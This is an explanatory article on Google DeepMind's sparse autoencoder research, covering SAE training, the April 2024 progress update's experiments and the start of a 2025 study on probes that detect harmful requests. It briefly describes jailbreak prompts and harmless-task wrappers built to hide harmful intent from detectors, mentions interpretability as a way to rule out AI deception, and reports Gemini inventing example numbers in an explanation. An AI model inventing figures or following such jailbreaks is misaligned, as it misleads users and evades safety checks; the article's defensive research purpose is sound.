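# Google DeepMind's forum reports of negative results on sparse autoencoders

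## What are sparse autoencoders, and why did Google DeepMind's team study them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, to split that activity into parts people can interpret. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by working out what its internal components compute. Two papers brought SAEs to language models in the autumn of 2023: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and the AI company Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues). Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, took up the method and worked on it through 2024.

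The team published papers on SAEs and also reported results in two posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Posts there also appear on LessWrong, a broader discussion site, where Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists the two together. The summary of the first, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), was published on 19 April 2024 alongside a much longer full post. Nanda wrote it with Arthur Conmy, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Tom Lieberum, János Kramár and Vikrant Varma. The update contains short write-ups, some reporting negative results, that did not meet the team's bar for a paper.

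The second post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, appeared in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that simple classifiers had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and announced that the team was deprioritising fundamental SAE research. Callum McDougall and Rohin Shah were new co-authors, and Varma was no longer listed.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

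A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The residual stream is the main running sum of these numbers, which each layer reads from and adds its output to.

In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If most neurons behave like this, a researcher would learn very little by interpreting an activation in the natural way, one number, or neuron, at a time.

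The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand fully. They trained a model to store five features (concepts or properties of the input) in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

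This works because concepts are sparse. Most are absent from most texts, so directions that overlap a little rarely interfere. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far the toy results carry over to real networks, and superposition in language models remained a hypothesis. The case for SAEs did not depend entirely on it, because if a method can rebuild activations from a few interpretable parts, those parts may be useful even where some of the model's computation works differently.

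### How an SAE works

An SAE assumes that each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, and tries to find the set. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation **x**, a list of *n* numbers, into a much longer list **f** of *M* numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the basic version,

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

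$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the two *W* are tables of weights that training adjusts, and the two **b** are constant offsets. Each of the *M* units is a latent, which researchers hope will stand for one concept. Many papers call it a feature; Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, chose "latent" to keep the SAE's units apart from whatever concepts the language model really uses. Each latent has a direction, stored as a column of the decoder's weights, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues, working on a layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations.

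Training lowers a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, where the error is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on a token, low. Because a count has no useful slope for ordinary training methods to follow, the basic SAE penalizes the sum instead. Researchers also fix every dictionary direction at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the directions to match, without making anything sparser.

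In a toy example of the two terms, activations have only two numbers and the SAE has four latents, which stand for French text, a question, computer code and a legal citation. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). French and code share an axis and would cancel if they appeared together, so this arrangement works only if they rarely do. Suppose the activation is **x** = (3, 0.2), which is strongly French and slightly a question. The encoder measures how far **x** points along each direction, subtracts an offset of 0.25 and sets negative results to zero, which leaves (2.75, 0, 0, 0). The decoder then outputs (2.75, 0).

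The squared error is 0.25² + 0.2², or about 0.10, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 1.375, for a total loss of about 1.48. The latents (3, 0.2, 0, 0) would rebuild the activation perfectly, but their penalty alone is 1.6. The sparser answer has the lower loss, with one active latent instead of two. But its French latent comes out at 2.75 when the true value is 3. Researchers call this bias "shrinkage", and removing it was one of the team's first projects.

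SAEs learn without labels, so nothing in the training refers to French or questions. People attach the meanings afterwards by looking at the texts on which a latent fires. Doing this by hand for thousands of latents takes too long, so Cunningham and colleagues automated the process. A language model reads some of those texts and writes a description, then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire on other text. The auto-interpretability score measures how well the predictions match where the latent actually fires. One of their latents, described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as responding to "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description was useless for predicting where the latent would fire.

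### Probes and steering vectors

Much of the later argument depends on how SAEs compare with older tools that need less compute. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train directly on labeled activations. Given examples of harmful and harmless requests, training finds a weight for each number in the activation, and the weighted sum is the score. It is also called a dense probe because it uses every number. A k-sparse probe is a classifier that may use only *k* SAE latents, perhaps one or twenty, so a person can look up what each seems to mean.

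Researchers commonly grade such classifiers by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 when every positive example scores above every negative one. The harder test uses out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differs in kind from the training data. A probe can do well in training by learning a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label there but has nothing to do with the concept. For example, if all the harmful requests in a training set happened to be long, a probe might learn to detect length and would then miss short harmful requests.

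A steering vector changes a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's full *Progress Update #1* describes the usual method of taking the residual stream from one prompt and adding it to the residual stream while the model processes another, so that the second output acquires properties of the first. Every SAE latent has a direction in the same space, so researchers can use that direction as a steering vector too.

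For any of these uses, the important comparison is with a baseline, the simplest existing method for the job. Smith and colleagues wanted the job to be a downstream task, such as detecting harmful requests, that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability. Finding interpretable latents would not count.

### What researchers hoped to find

To train a probe, researchers must first think of a concept and collect examples of it. An SAE requires neither step, so it might find things in a model that nobody had thought to look for. The most ambitious hopes for SAEs came from this possibility.

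Elhage and colleagues had explained the reasoning before SAEs became popular. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never, for example, deliberately deceive people. Testing can't provide this because no test covers every input. But with a complete list of the features a network can represent, researchers could make claims about all of them, including that certain harmful mechanisms do not exist. This plan became known as enumerative safety. In a 2025 comment on the team's second post, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, recalled that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step toward it. Marks had never shared the premise, and doubted that exhaustive interpretability would be much more useful than approximate interpretability.

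Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued that enumerative safety requires a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set that is not unique would change with the training settings, an incomplete set could lack the concept that matters, and units that are not atomic may be mixtures of simpler ones. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which Nanda co-wrote, gave evidence against completeness and atomicity. Small SAEs missed information that larger ones captured. When the researchers trained another SAE on a large SAE's dictionary, many of the large SAE's latents broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE.

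Another known defect is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not fire on "snake" because a snake latent already does. Anyone who relied on the general latent would get an incomplete list, with no indication of which words were missing.

There was also a more modest case for SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues hoped SAEs would help researchers detect and fix hallucinations, debug unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. Smith and colleagues later argued that several such goals do not require the model's "true" concepts, and that a decent approximation might be enough. This weaker hope is much easier to test, because SAEs that give a good enough approximation should already be useful for some tasks.

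### Why progress was hard to measure

Cunningham and colleagues formalized the aim by assuming that every activation is a sparse combination of unknown vectors, the network's real features. They wanted a dictionary with a close match for each vector. Nobody knows these vectors for a language model, so researchers can't directly check whether a dictionary meets that aim. They can plant known features in a toy network and see whether an SAE recovers them, but success there guarantees little about a model trained on billions of words.

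Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory. One candidate, based on the total information needed to describe the data, failed because it did not match how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead used a combination of manual inspection, how often latents fired, reconstruction error and toy models.

Researchers came to judge SAEs by a measurable trade-off between sparsity (L0) and reconstruction quality. A common measure of reconstruction quality is "loss recovered", which is based on how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. For one SAE in the April 2024 update, using the reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeros raised it above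 10, so the SAE recovered about 97.5%. Training several SAEs with different values of λ gives a curve, and a new design counts as an improvement if its curve shows better reconstruction at every level of sparsity.

A better curve doesn't prove that an SAE has found better concepts, as the toy SAE shows. Suppose many texts are French questions, with activations near (3, 3). Two latents, French and question, rebuild this point exactly with values that add up to 6 and an L0 of two. A single latent for "French question", pointing halfway between them, also rebuilds it exactly, with a value of 4.24 and an L0 of one. The merged latent scores better on both measures, although French and question are the simpler concepts. Lieberum and colleagues thought it plausible that large SAEs use some of their extra capacity for frequent combinations like this, and could not say whether that made the SAEs more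 or less useful. Google DeepMind had conceded in April 2024 that the lack of a ground truth made the basic science of SAEs hard to do on language models. Its researchers also thought they had no really good way to compare SAEs apart from slow manual analysis.

### What the team built in 2024

Most of the team's papers that year tried to improve the curve. In April 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) presented Gated SAEs, which address shrinkage. A basic SAE's encoder both decides which latents are active and estimates how strongly. The penalty is necessary for that decision but distorts the estimate, so a Gated SAE separates the two and applies the penalty only to the decision. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as basic SAEs for comparable reconstruction.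 Training them took up to 1.5 times as much computing power, so the researchers gave the basic SAEs 50% more latents for a fair comparison. A small double-blind study found the two designs' latents similarly interpretable, without settling which was better.

In July came a simpler design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero below a threshold and leaves it untouched above. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.25 removes the stray 0.2 and keeps the French latent at its full value of 3. They also dropped the stand-in penalty and penalised the count of active latents directly:

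$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_0$$

Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually changes nothing for a given activation, which leaves no signal about which way to move it. But the loss changes smoothly when averaged over many activations, and the researchers estimated its slope from the cases that fell close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's openly available language models, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at any given sparsity. They matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs, a rival design that keeps only the *K* largest latents. The three designs differed little in interpretability, as judged by both human raters and automated scoring.

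The largest project was Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues released in August 2024. The cost of training SAEs had kept many researchers outside the big companies from studying them on capable models, so the team trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and on selected layers of the 27B model, and released the weights. The main release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there were more than 2,000 SAEs. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations on disk. The work used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes.

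Nanda wrote a list of open problems to accompany the first release, for researchers who would use the release. One was whether SAEs really find the "true" concepts in a model. Others concerned practical tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. For these tasks, Nanda asked for comparisons with fair baselines.

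## What did the April 2024 progress update report?

The update came out four months before Gemma Scope, when the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. It contains seven write-ups, which the team called snippets. Six describe experiments, mostly on GPT-2 XL (a 2019 OpenAI model), the Pythia family of open research models and transformers with only one or two layers. The seventh describes software. Google DeepMind asked readers to treat the snippets like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and expected at least some of them to be wrong. The team judged only one snippet, on toy models, to be negative overall. Most of the others include both a gain and a failure.

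### Steering GPT-2 XL

Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tested whether SAEs could help with something other than interpretability. They tried to decompose two steering vectors, for anger and weddings, that Alexander Turner and colleagues had published in 2023. They used SAEs trained on GPT-2 XL's residual stream, each with 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 60. More than half of the latents were dead (they had stopped firing), and Conmy and Nanda did not think the SAEs were particularly good.

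To score a steering vector, the researchers counted how often the steered model's text contained a word from a list on the target theme. They measured the damage from steering by how much worse the model predicted ordinary text with the vector added. Adding a larger multiple of a vector usually steers the model more strongly and does more damage, so they tried many multiples and compared the resulting trade-off curves.

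Turner and colleagues had made the anger vector by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" just before layer 20. They added the difference while the model read a prompt beginning "I think you're". GPT-2 XL splits "Anger" into two tokens, and Conmy and Nanda found that a single latent accounted for 16% of the total latent activity on the second. The texts on which this latent fired most were clearly about anger. Adding its direction alone at the word "think" did better than the published vector on both measures, producing more angry text for the same damage. The best setting used just over 30 times the strength at which the latent had fired on the "Anger" token.

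The word count is a rough measure. Google DeepMind printed four sample continuations, and three contain a word on the anger list. The fourth calls the reader a fool and a child but contains no word on the list.

The results were less good for the published wedding vector, which is the difference between the prompts "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Nearly all the latents in it were interpretable, including two for the word "wedding" and others for "talk", "about" and "constantly", but many were very literal. The largest responded to the spaces that Turner's method adds to make the two prompts equally long.

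Conmy and Nanda built a new vector from hand-picked latents for weddings, talking and "constantly", but the original vector did better across the whole curve. They came closer by running the activations for both prompts through the SAE and subtracting one output from the other. That vector was slightly better than the original at very low and very high strengths and notably worse in between. Among other things, the hand-picked vector lacked latents that fired on the *negative* prompt, the one with "do not". Adding the top three or five of these to a vector built only from the positive prompt improved it drastically. Conmy and Nanda did not know why these latents mattered so much, and thought the measure itself might be at fault.

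Removing latents from the original steering vector worked better than building a new vector out of latents. The original vector steered better after the team removed the two directions for padding spaces. This method doesn't require the SAE to reconstruct the vector accurately, because the SAE only has to identify the irrelevant parts.

Conmy and Nanda called their evidence tentative, but they were excited because it suggested that the model really uses SAE latents. Before, they had thought it much more likely that latents were just clusters in the data. One clear win on one theme in one model is weak evidence that the model uses them. Larger benchmarks later tested SAE steering against many other methods.

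*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, a 2024 paper by other researchers (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi), gives a likely reason for some of the trouble with the weddings steering vector. They used Gemma Scope SAEs on a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. When they fed the vector straight into the SAE, the top latents were almost the same as for a vector of zeros. The strongest latent's activation was 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros. Steering vectors are much smaller than ordinary activations, so the encoder's constant offsets outweigh them.

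The researchers also found that 51.2% of the latents active on either set of prompts fired more strongly on the negative ones. A correct breakdown of the vector would therefore include negative amounts of many latents, which an SAE cannot output. This fits the April finding about the "do not" prompt. Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding the two sets of prompts separately, then subtracting one result from the other. Conmy and Nanda had already done this for the one wedding pair, so the remedy may not be enough when there are few examples. A commenter on the April post suggested averaging over many more pairs to cancel out irrelevant latents, but the team had not tried this.

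### Replacing the encoder with a search

Lewis Smith's snippet on inference-time optimisation separates two jobs of an SAE. Training has to produce a good dictionary of directions. Then, for each new activation, the encoder chooses a few of those directions and the amount of each in one quick step. When an SAE performs badly, it is hard to know whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the problem. Smith kept the dictionary of a trained SAE and replaced the encoder with a search for the best amounts.

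The encoder is weak because it computes a value for each direction separately. Suppose a toy dictionary has the directions French (1, 0) and question (0, 1), and a merged direction for "French question" at (0.8, 0.6). The activation (3, 0) is purely French. An encoder that projects the activation onto each direction and subtracts 0.25 gives French 2.75, but also gives "French question" 2.15, although the text contains no question. A search that first assigns 3 to French stops there, because that reconstructs the activation exactly.

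Finding the best combination is NP-hard, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it was probably intractable for dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of directions. Smith therefore used an approximate method from the matching pursuit family. In its simplest form, matching pursuit picks the direction that lines up best with the activation, subtracts the activation's component in that direction, and repeats with the remainder until it has used the permitted number of latents.

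The simple form never revises an earlier choice. For the activation (3, 2), it picks "French question" first, with an amount of 3.6. If amounts cannot be negative, it then adds 0.12 of French, and the two together rebuild (3, 2.16). The same two directions with amounts of 3.33 and 0.33 would rebuild the activation exactly. A refinement called orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all the amounts exactly after every pick, but the calculation suits AI chips poorly. Smith chose gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies had published in 2008, because it corrects the amounts approximately using only operations that those chips do quickly. If **x** is the activation, the columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions and **w** holds the amounts, all zero at first, each round goes as follows:

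1. Compute the remainder, **r** = **x** − *D***w**.
2. Measure how well every direction lines up with the remainder, *D*ᵀ**r**, and add the best one to the chosen set.
3. Keep these measurements for the chosen directions and set the others to zero. Call the result **g**. It gives the direction in which to adjust the amounts.
4. Update the amounts, replacing any negative ones with zero:

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}+\alpha\,\mathbf{g}),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{c}},\qquad \mathbf{c}=D\mathbf{g}$$

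A step of size α changes the remainder to **r** − α**c**, and the formula gives the α that makes the new remainder shortest. At most 20 latents are active after 20 rounds, so researchers can set the sparsity when they use the dictionary, without training another SAE.

Smith then used the search to compare dictionaries at the same sparsity. He took SAEs trained on a one-layer model with different sparsity penalties and ran the search on each dictionary at a range of L0 values. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99. Even when the search could use only a few latents, this dictionary beat those from SAEs trained to be that sparse. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly, so the search alone does not explain the result. The team saw the same pattern in larger models. It reached a similar conclusion with a cruder method that kept the SAE's own encoder and set all but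 the largest latents to zero.

Smith found this striking because it suggested that researchers should train SAEs to be less sparse than they want and then cut the number of latents. But he cautioned that the encoders of basic SAEs leave many latents barely active. These latents raise L0 without contributing much, so an SAE with a measured L0 of 99 may rely on far fewer. Later that month, Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated the finding on the basic SAEs they compared with Gated SAEs, and gave the same warning. The best basic dictionary in their comparison came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99 and was about as good as the best Gated one, which was trained at an L0 of about 20.

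*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gave better evidence for the high-L0 finding. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. At 11 the SAE learned the true features. At 18 it still learned many of them, but at 5 every latent was contaminated with parts of other features. The contaminated SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features with the same L0 had 4.88, so training to minimise error leads to the wrong dictionary when the L0 is too low. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training also learned the true features, but one whose L0 started at 2 never fully recovered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

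It was less clear whether the search gives more interpretable results than the encoder. Smith looked at a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference. The two methods agreed closely where a latent was strongly active, but barely at all where it was weakly active. A commenter guessed that the search improved reconstruction mostly by doing uninterpretable things at low activation levels. Smith was pretty confident that this was wrong. The team had found that gradient pursuit still did better than letting the encoder pick the latents and optimising only their activations, so it must also have picked better latents for reconstruction. But the team had not run a blind comparison of interpretability, and did not yet advise anyone to replace their encoders.

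Anthropic's researchers had objected that a language model probably does not run an iterative search to read its own features, so a powerful search might find "features" that the model never uses. Smith found this argument reasonable but had seen no evidence either way.

More later work has built on this idea than on anything else in the update. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that a standard SAE encoder cannot always find the right latents, even when a better method can. On GPT-2, encoders with more layers gave more interpretable latents. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) built a dictionary from real activations instead of training an SAE. Their method adds an activation whenever matching pursuit reconstructs it poorly from those already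 stored, and labels it with the prompt and token that produced it. Building a dictionary took about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, so the researchers could do it for language models with up to 405 billion parameters. Reconstruction was similar to an SAE's or slightly worse on Pythia models, and substantially worse on Gemma 2.

Smith had also told the commenter that it was worth using gradient pursuit during training and getting rid of SAEs entirely. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a similar method, an SAE that uses matching pursuit instead of an encoder from the start of training. Users can change the number of active latents after training, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains. By October 2026 the results were mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones, but they took much longer to train and made worse sparse probes,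 according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave the most direct answer to Smith's original question of whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault. The paper tested SAEs on artificial data with new combinations of known features. Replacing the encoder with a search on the same dictionary did not close the gap, but the same kind of search with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly. The SAE's dictionary contained substantially wrong directions. A better encoder can help, but at least in this setting the dictionary was the larger problem.

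### Reviving dead latents

More than half the latents in the steering SAEs had died, which was a common problem. The sparsity penalty pushes latents towards zero, and once a latent stops firing, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so training has no signal to revive it. The team usually dealt with this by resampling, which meant periodically finding the dead latents and resetting their weights to target activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

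In January 2024 Anthropic's Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton had proposed an alternative called ghost grads. It adds a loss term that trains the dead latents alone to predict the error left by the live ones. For this term only, an exponential function replaces the ReLU, so dead latents have some output and training can adjust them.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan tried to replicate the benefit of ghost grads. The method did better than training with no remedy for dead latents, but typically worse than resampling. He worked through the formula for the updates and found that the size of a dead latent's update depends on how many other latents are dead, though it shouldn't. Ghost grads rescales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the activation, so a single dead latent gets all of the rescaling, and its update can be orders of magnitude larger than it would be among thousands of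 dead latents. He multiplied the extra term by the fraction of latents that were dead, for example 0.1 if 10% were. With this change, ghost grads roughly matched resampling on models ranging from one layer to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Neither method was clearly better, so the team kept resampling.

Details of the code mattered a great deal. Training sometimes collapsed because latents marked as dead occasionally fired strongly and the exponential turned this into a huge number. Rajamanoharan stopped the collapses by capping the exponential. Joseph Bloom, whose SAEs had inspired the steering work, noted in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that a bug had kept ghost grads from working as intended in his training. His SAEs were still quite good. Anthropic disclosed on its Transformer Circuits Thread that its code had wrongly treated every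 latent as dead at the start of training. Anthropic had seen better results this way, and so did Rajamanoharan with the original method. The advantage disappeared with his corrected version, probably because treating every latent as dead had been hiding the scaling problem.

Ghost grads soon mattered less. Also in April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that a new training recipe, which used neither ghost grads nor resampling, left fewer than 1% of latents dead at the end of training. Researchers continued to revive latents with an extra loss term, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did in their 2025 training.

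A shorter snippet by Rajamanoharan tested other training tips that Anthropic had published in February. Setting one parameter of the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) to zero sometimes helped and never hurt, so the team adopted it. Letting dictionary directions be shorter than length one made no difference to performance, and removing the offset that the SAE subtracts from its input was neutral or slightly harmful. The team rejected both changes and made the same choices in its Gated SAE paper. Anthropic meanwhile removed the length limit completely and changed the sparsity penalty to account for each direction's length, which it considered its most important improvement. The team had tested only the milder version, with the old penalty.

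### Toy models and compiled programs

Smith also looked for test beds with known features to check a dictionary against, since a real language model has none. He began with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but SAEs behaved differently on them than on language models. As Smith varied an SAE's size and sparsity, there was a sharp change when the SAE had the right number of latents, which the team had never seen so cleanly in a language model. The SAEs also usually recovered the features perfectly without resampling or ghost grads, whereas SAEs for real models needed such techniques. The toy models were therefore a poor test of methods for training better SAEs, because the basic SAE already solved the problem.

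Next he tried Tracr, a tool that compiles a program written in a special language into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what the model computes. But Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimension, so there is no superposition for an SAE to undo. Tracr's creators had tried to add superposition by learning to compress the model into fewer dimensions, and Smith built on their work.

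The compressed models often stopped running the original program. If training can adjust a fixed layer's inputs and outputs, that layer can end up computing something else, so the known answer is no longer correct. In one of the creators' examples, a 14-dimensional model seemed to compress to about half that size with little loss. After looking more closely, Smith was not convinced that it still followed the program, because the compressed model made mistakes and the program by design makes none.

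Smith also came to doubt that superposition should appear in these models at all. A language model can let two circuits share dimensions if it rarely needs both at once. A Tracr model always does the same task and needs all its variables together, so sharing would cause constant interference. He gave up on compression and published the negative result to save others the effort. The failure was in the test bed, and the results provide little evidence about whether SAEs work on language models. He suggested that future tests use models trained on simple tasks that researchers had already studied closely, such as the board game Othello.

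Toy models did prove useful when researchers made them less simple. In the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, features tend to appear together or apart, as concepts in language do. This led the SAEs to mix features when the L0 was too low. The researchers then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B.

### Automated interpretation and software

Tom Lieberum tried auto-interpretability scoring with Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest language model. Gemini did well on latents that respond to a single token but poorly on those that depend on several earlier words, especially distant ones. It was also badly calibrated. It nearly always chose 0 or 10 when asked to predict how strongly a latent would fire on a scale from 0 to 10, which added a lot of noise.

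Lieberum warned that language models will produce an explanation, however bad, for any set of texts, so the prediction step is essential. A subtler risk is bias, because a new SAE design that produced more single-token latents and fewer subtle ones could score higher despite losing the latents that researchers care about most. The team had not seen this happen but thought it plausible.

The most encouraging result was Gemini's explanation of a latent from a one-layer model, which the researchers had tried for only 30 seconds to explain themselves, without success. Gemini's explanation was that the latent fired after "why", or after a possessive and a noun such as "my father", especially when the noun named a group or organisation. The team liked the answer, though some of the example numbers it cited were made up. The researchers planned to keep scoring a random sample of latents without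 drawing strong conclusions.

János Kramár's snippet, which has little to do with SAEs, describes tools for reading and changing a model's activations while it runs in JAX, Google DeepMind's main machine learning library. Researchers can step through the activations in an ordinary loop and alter any of them, without keeping their own copy of the model's code. In early tests, a separate change to how the tools handle repeated layers made medium-sized models compile several times faster. The team released the software as the Mishax library in July 2024.

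## How did sparse autoencoders do at detecting harmful requests?

By the end of 2024, the team knew how to make SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but it had little evidence that they were useful for anything else. For the March 2025 post, it therefore compared probes built from SAE latents with ordinary linear probes, which don't use SAEs. The team trained both to recognise requests for harmful help, then tested them on a different kind of prompt. The ordinary probes did almost perfectly, and the SAE probes did worse.

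### Why the team chose this task

Smith and colleagues thought it would be a good sign if SAEs beat a well-built baseline on a practical task. It would also be encouraging if SAEs came close to the baseline while working differently, and even if they failed, the task could be used to test later SAEs.

The team wanted a task with an objective measure that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which SAEs might plausibly have an advantage. Detecting harmful intent seemed to qualify, because a company that runs a chat model wants to know when a user is asking for help to hurt someone. The team labelled the request and ignored the model's response, because a successful jailbreak stops the model from refusing but the user's intent is still harmful. A probe that only detected refusal would fail on these prompts, which matter most.

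The team didn't expect SAEs to beat a dense probe on familiar data, but hoped they would on out-of-distribution data, where the dense probe's freedom to use the whole activation might be a weakness. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a dense probe trained on about 4,000 prompts has nearly one adjustable weight per prompt and can easily learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that uses 20 latents has only 20 weights and a constant.

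In making this prediction, the team assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts. Some, like danger and violence, are part of what makes a request harmful, while others, like typical jailbreak phrasing, only tend to accompany it. The team also assumed that an SAE would give each concept its own latent or a small cluster of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to pick the important concepts and could not also fit subtle quirks of the dataset. After seeing the results, the team was much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on OOD data, and Marks objected that it need not.

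### How the experiment worked

The researchers used Gemma 2 9B IT, a Google model trained to follow instructions, and took residual stream activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. For training, they contrasted harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set for testing safety measures, with ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions.

They then made the task harder in two ways. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts, so that the requests looked less harmful than they were. They also wrapped potentially harmful text in harmless tasks, for example by asking how many words it contained. A probe that only spotted alarming words would get these wrong. The team kept some jailbreaks and some harmless tasks out of training:

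| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench and Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a string of characters found by automated search | Another role-play prompt and one from a public collection |
| Harmless tasks | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a numbered list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |

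After these changes there were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set, which made the OOD test harder. It avoided very long jailbreaks because collecting activations for them slowed the work. Two role-play prompts, one in the training set and one in the OOD set, are still fairly similar, so the jailbreaks changed less than the datasets did.

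A prompt has many tokens and each has its own activation, so the researchers also had to decide where to apply the probe. One option was a fixed token. They used the marker that closes the user's turn, which comes five tokens before the model's answer begins. The other option was max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. If a latent for violence has the values 0, 4 and 0 on three tokens, its pooled value is 4. For latent *j* on the tokens *t* of a prompt,

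$$m_j=\max_t f_j(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

and a *k*-sparse probe computes its score from a small set *S* of *k* latents:

$$s=b+\sum_{j\in S} w_j\,m_j$$

A dense probe instead computes *b* + **w**·**x** from the raw activation.

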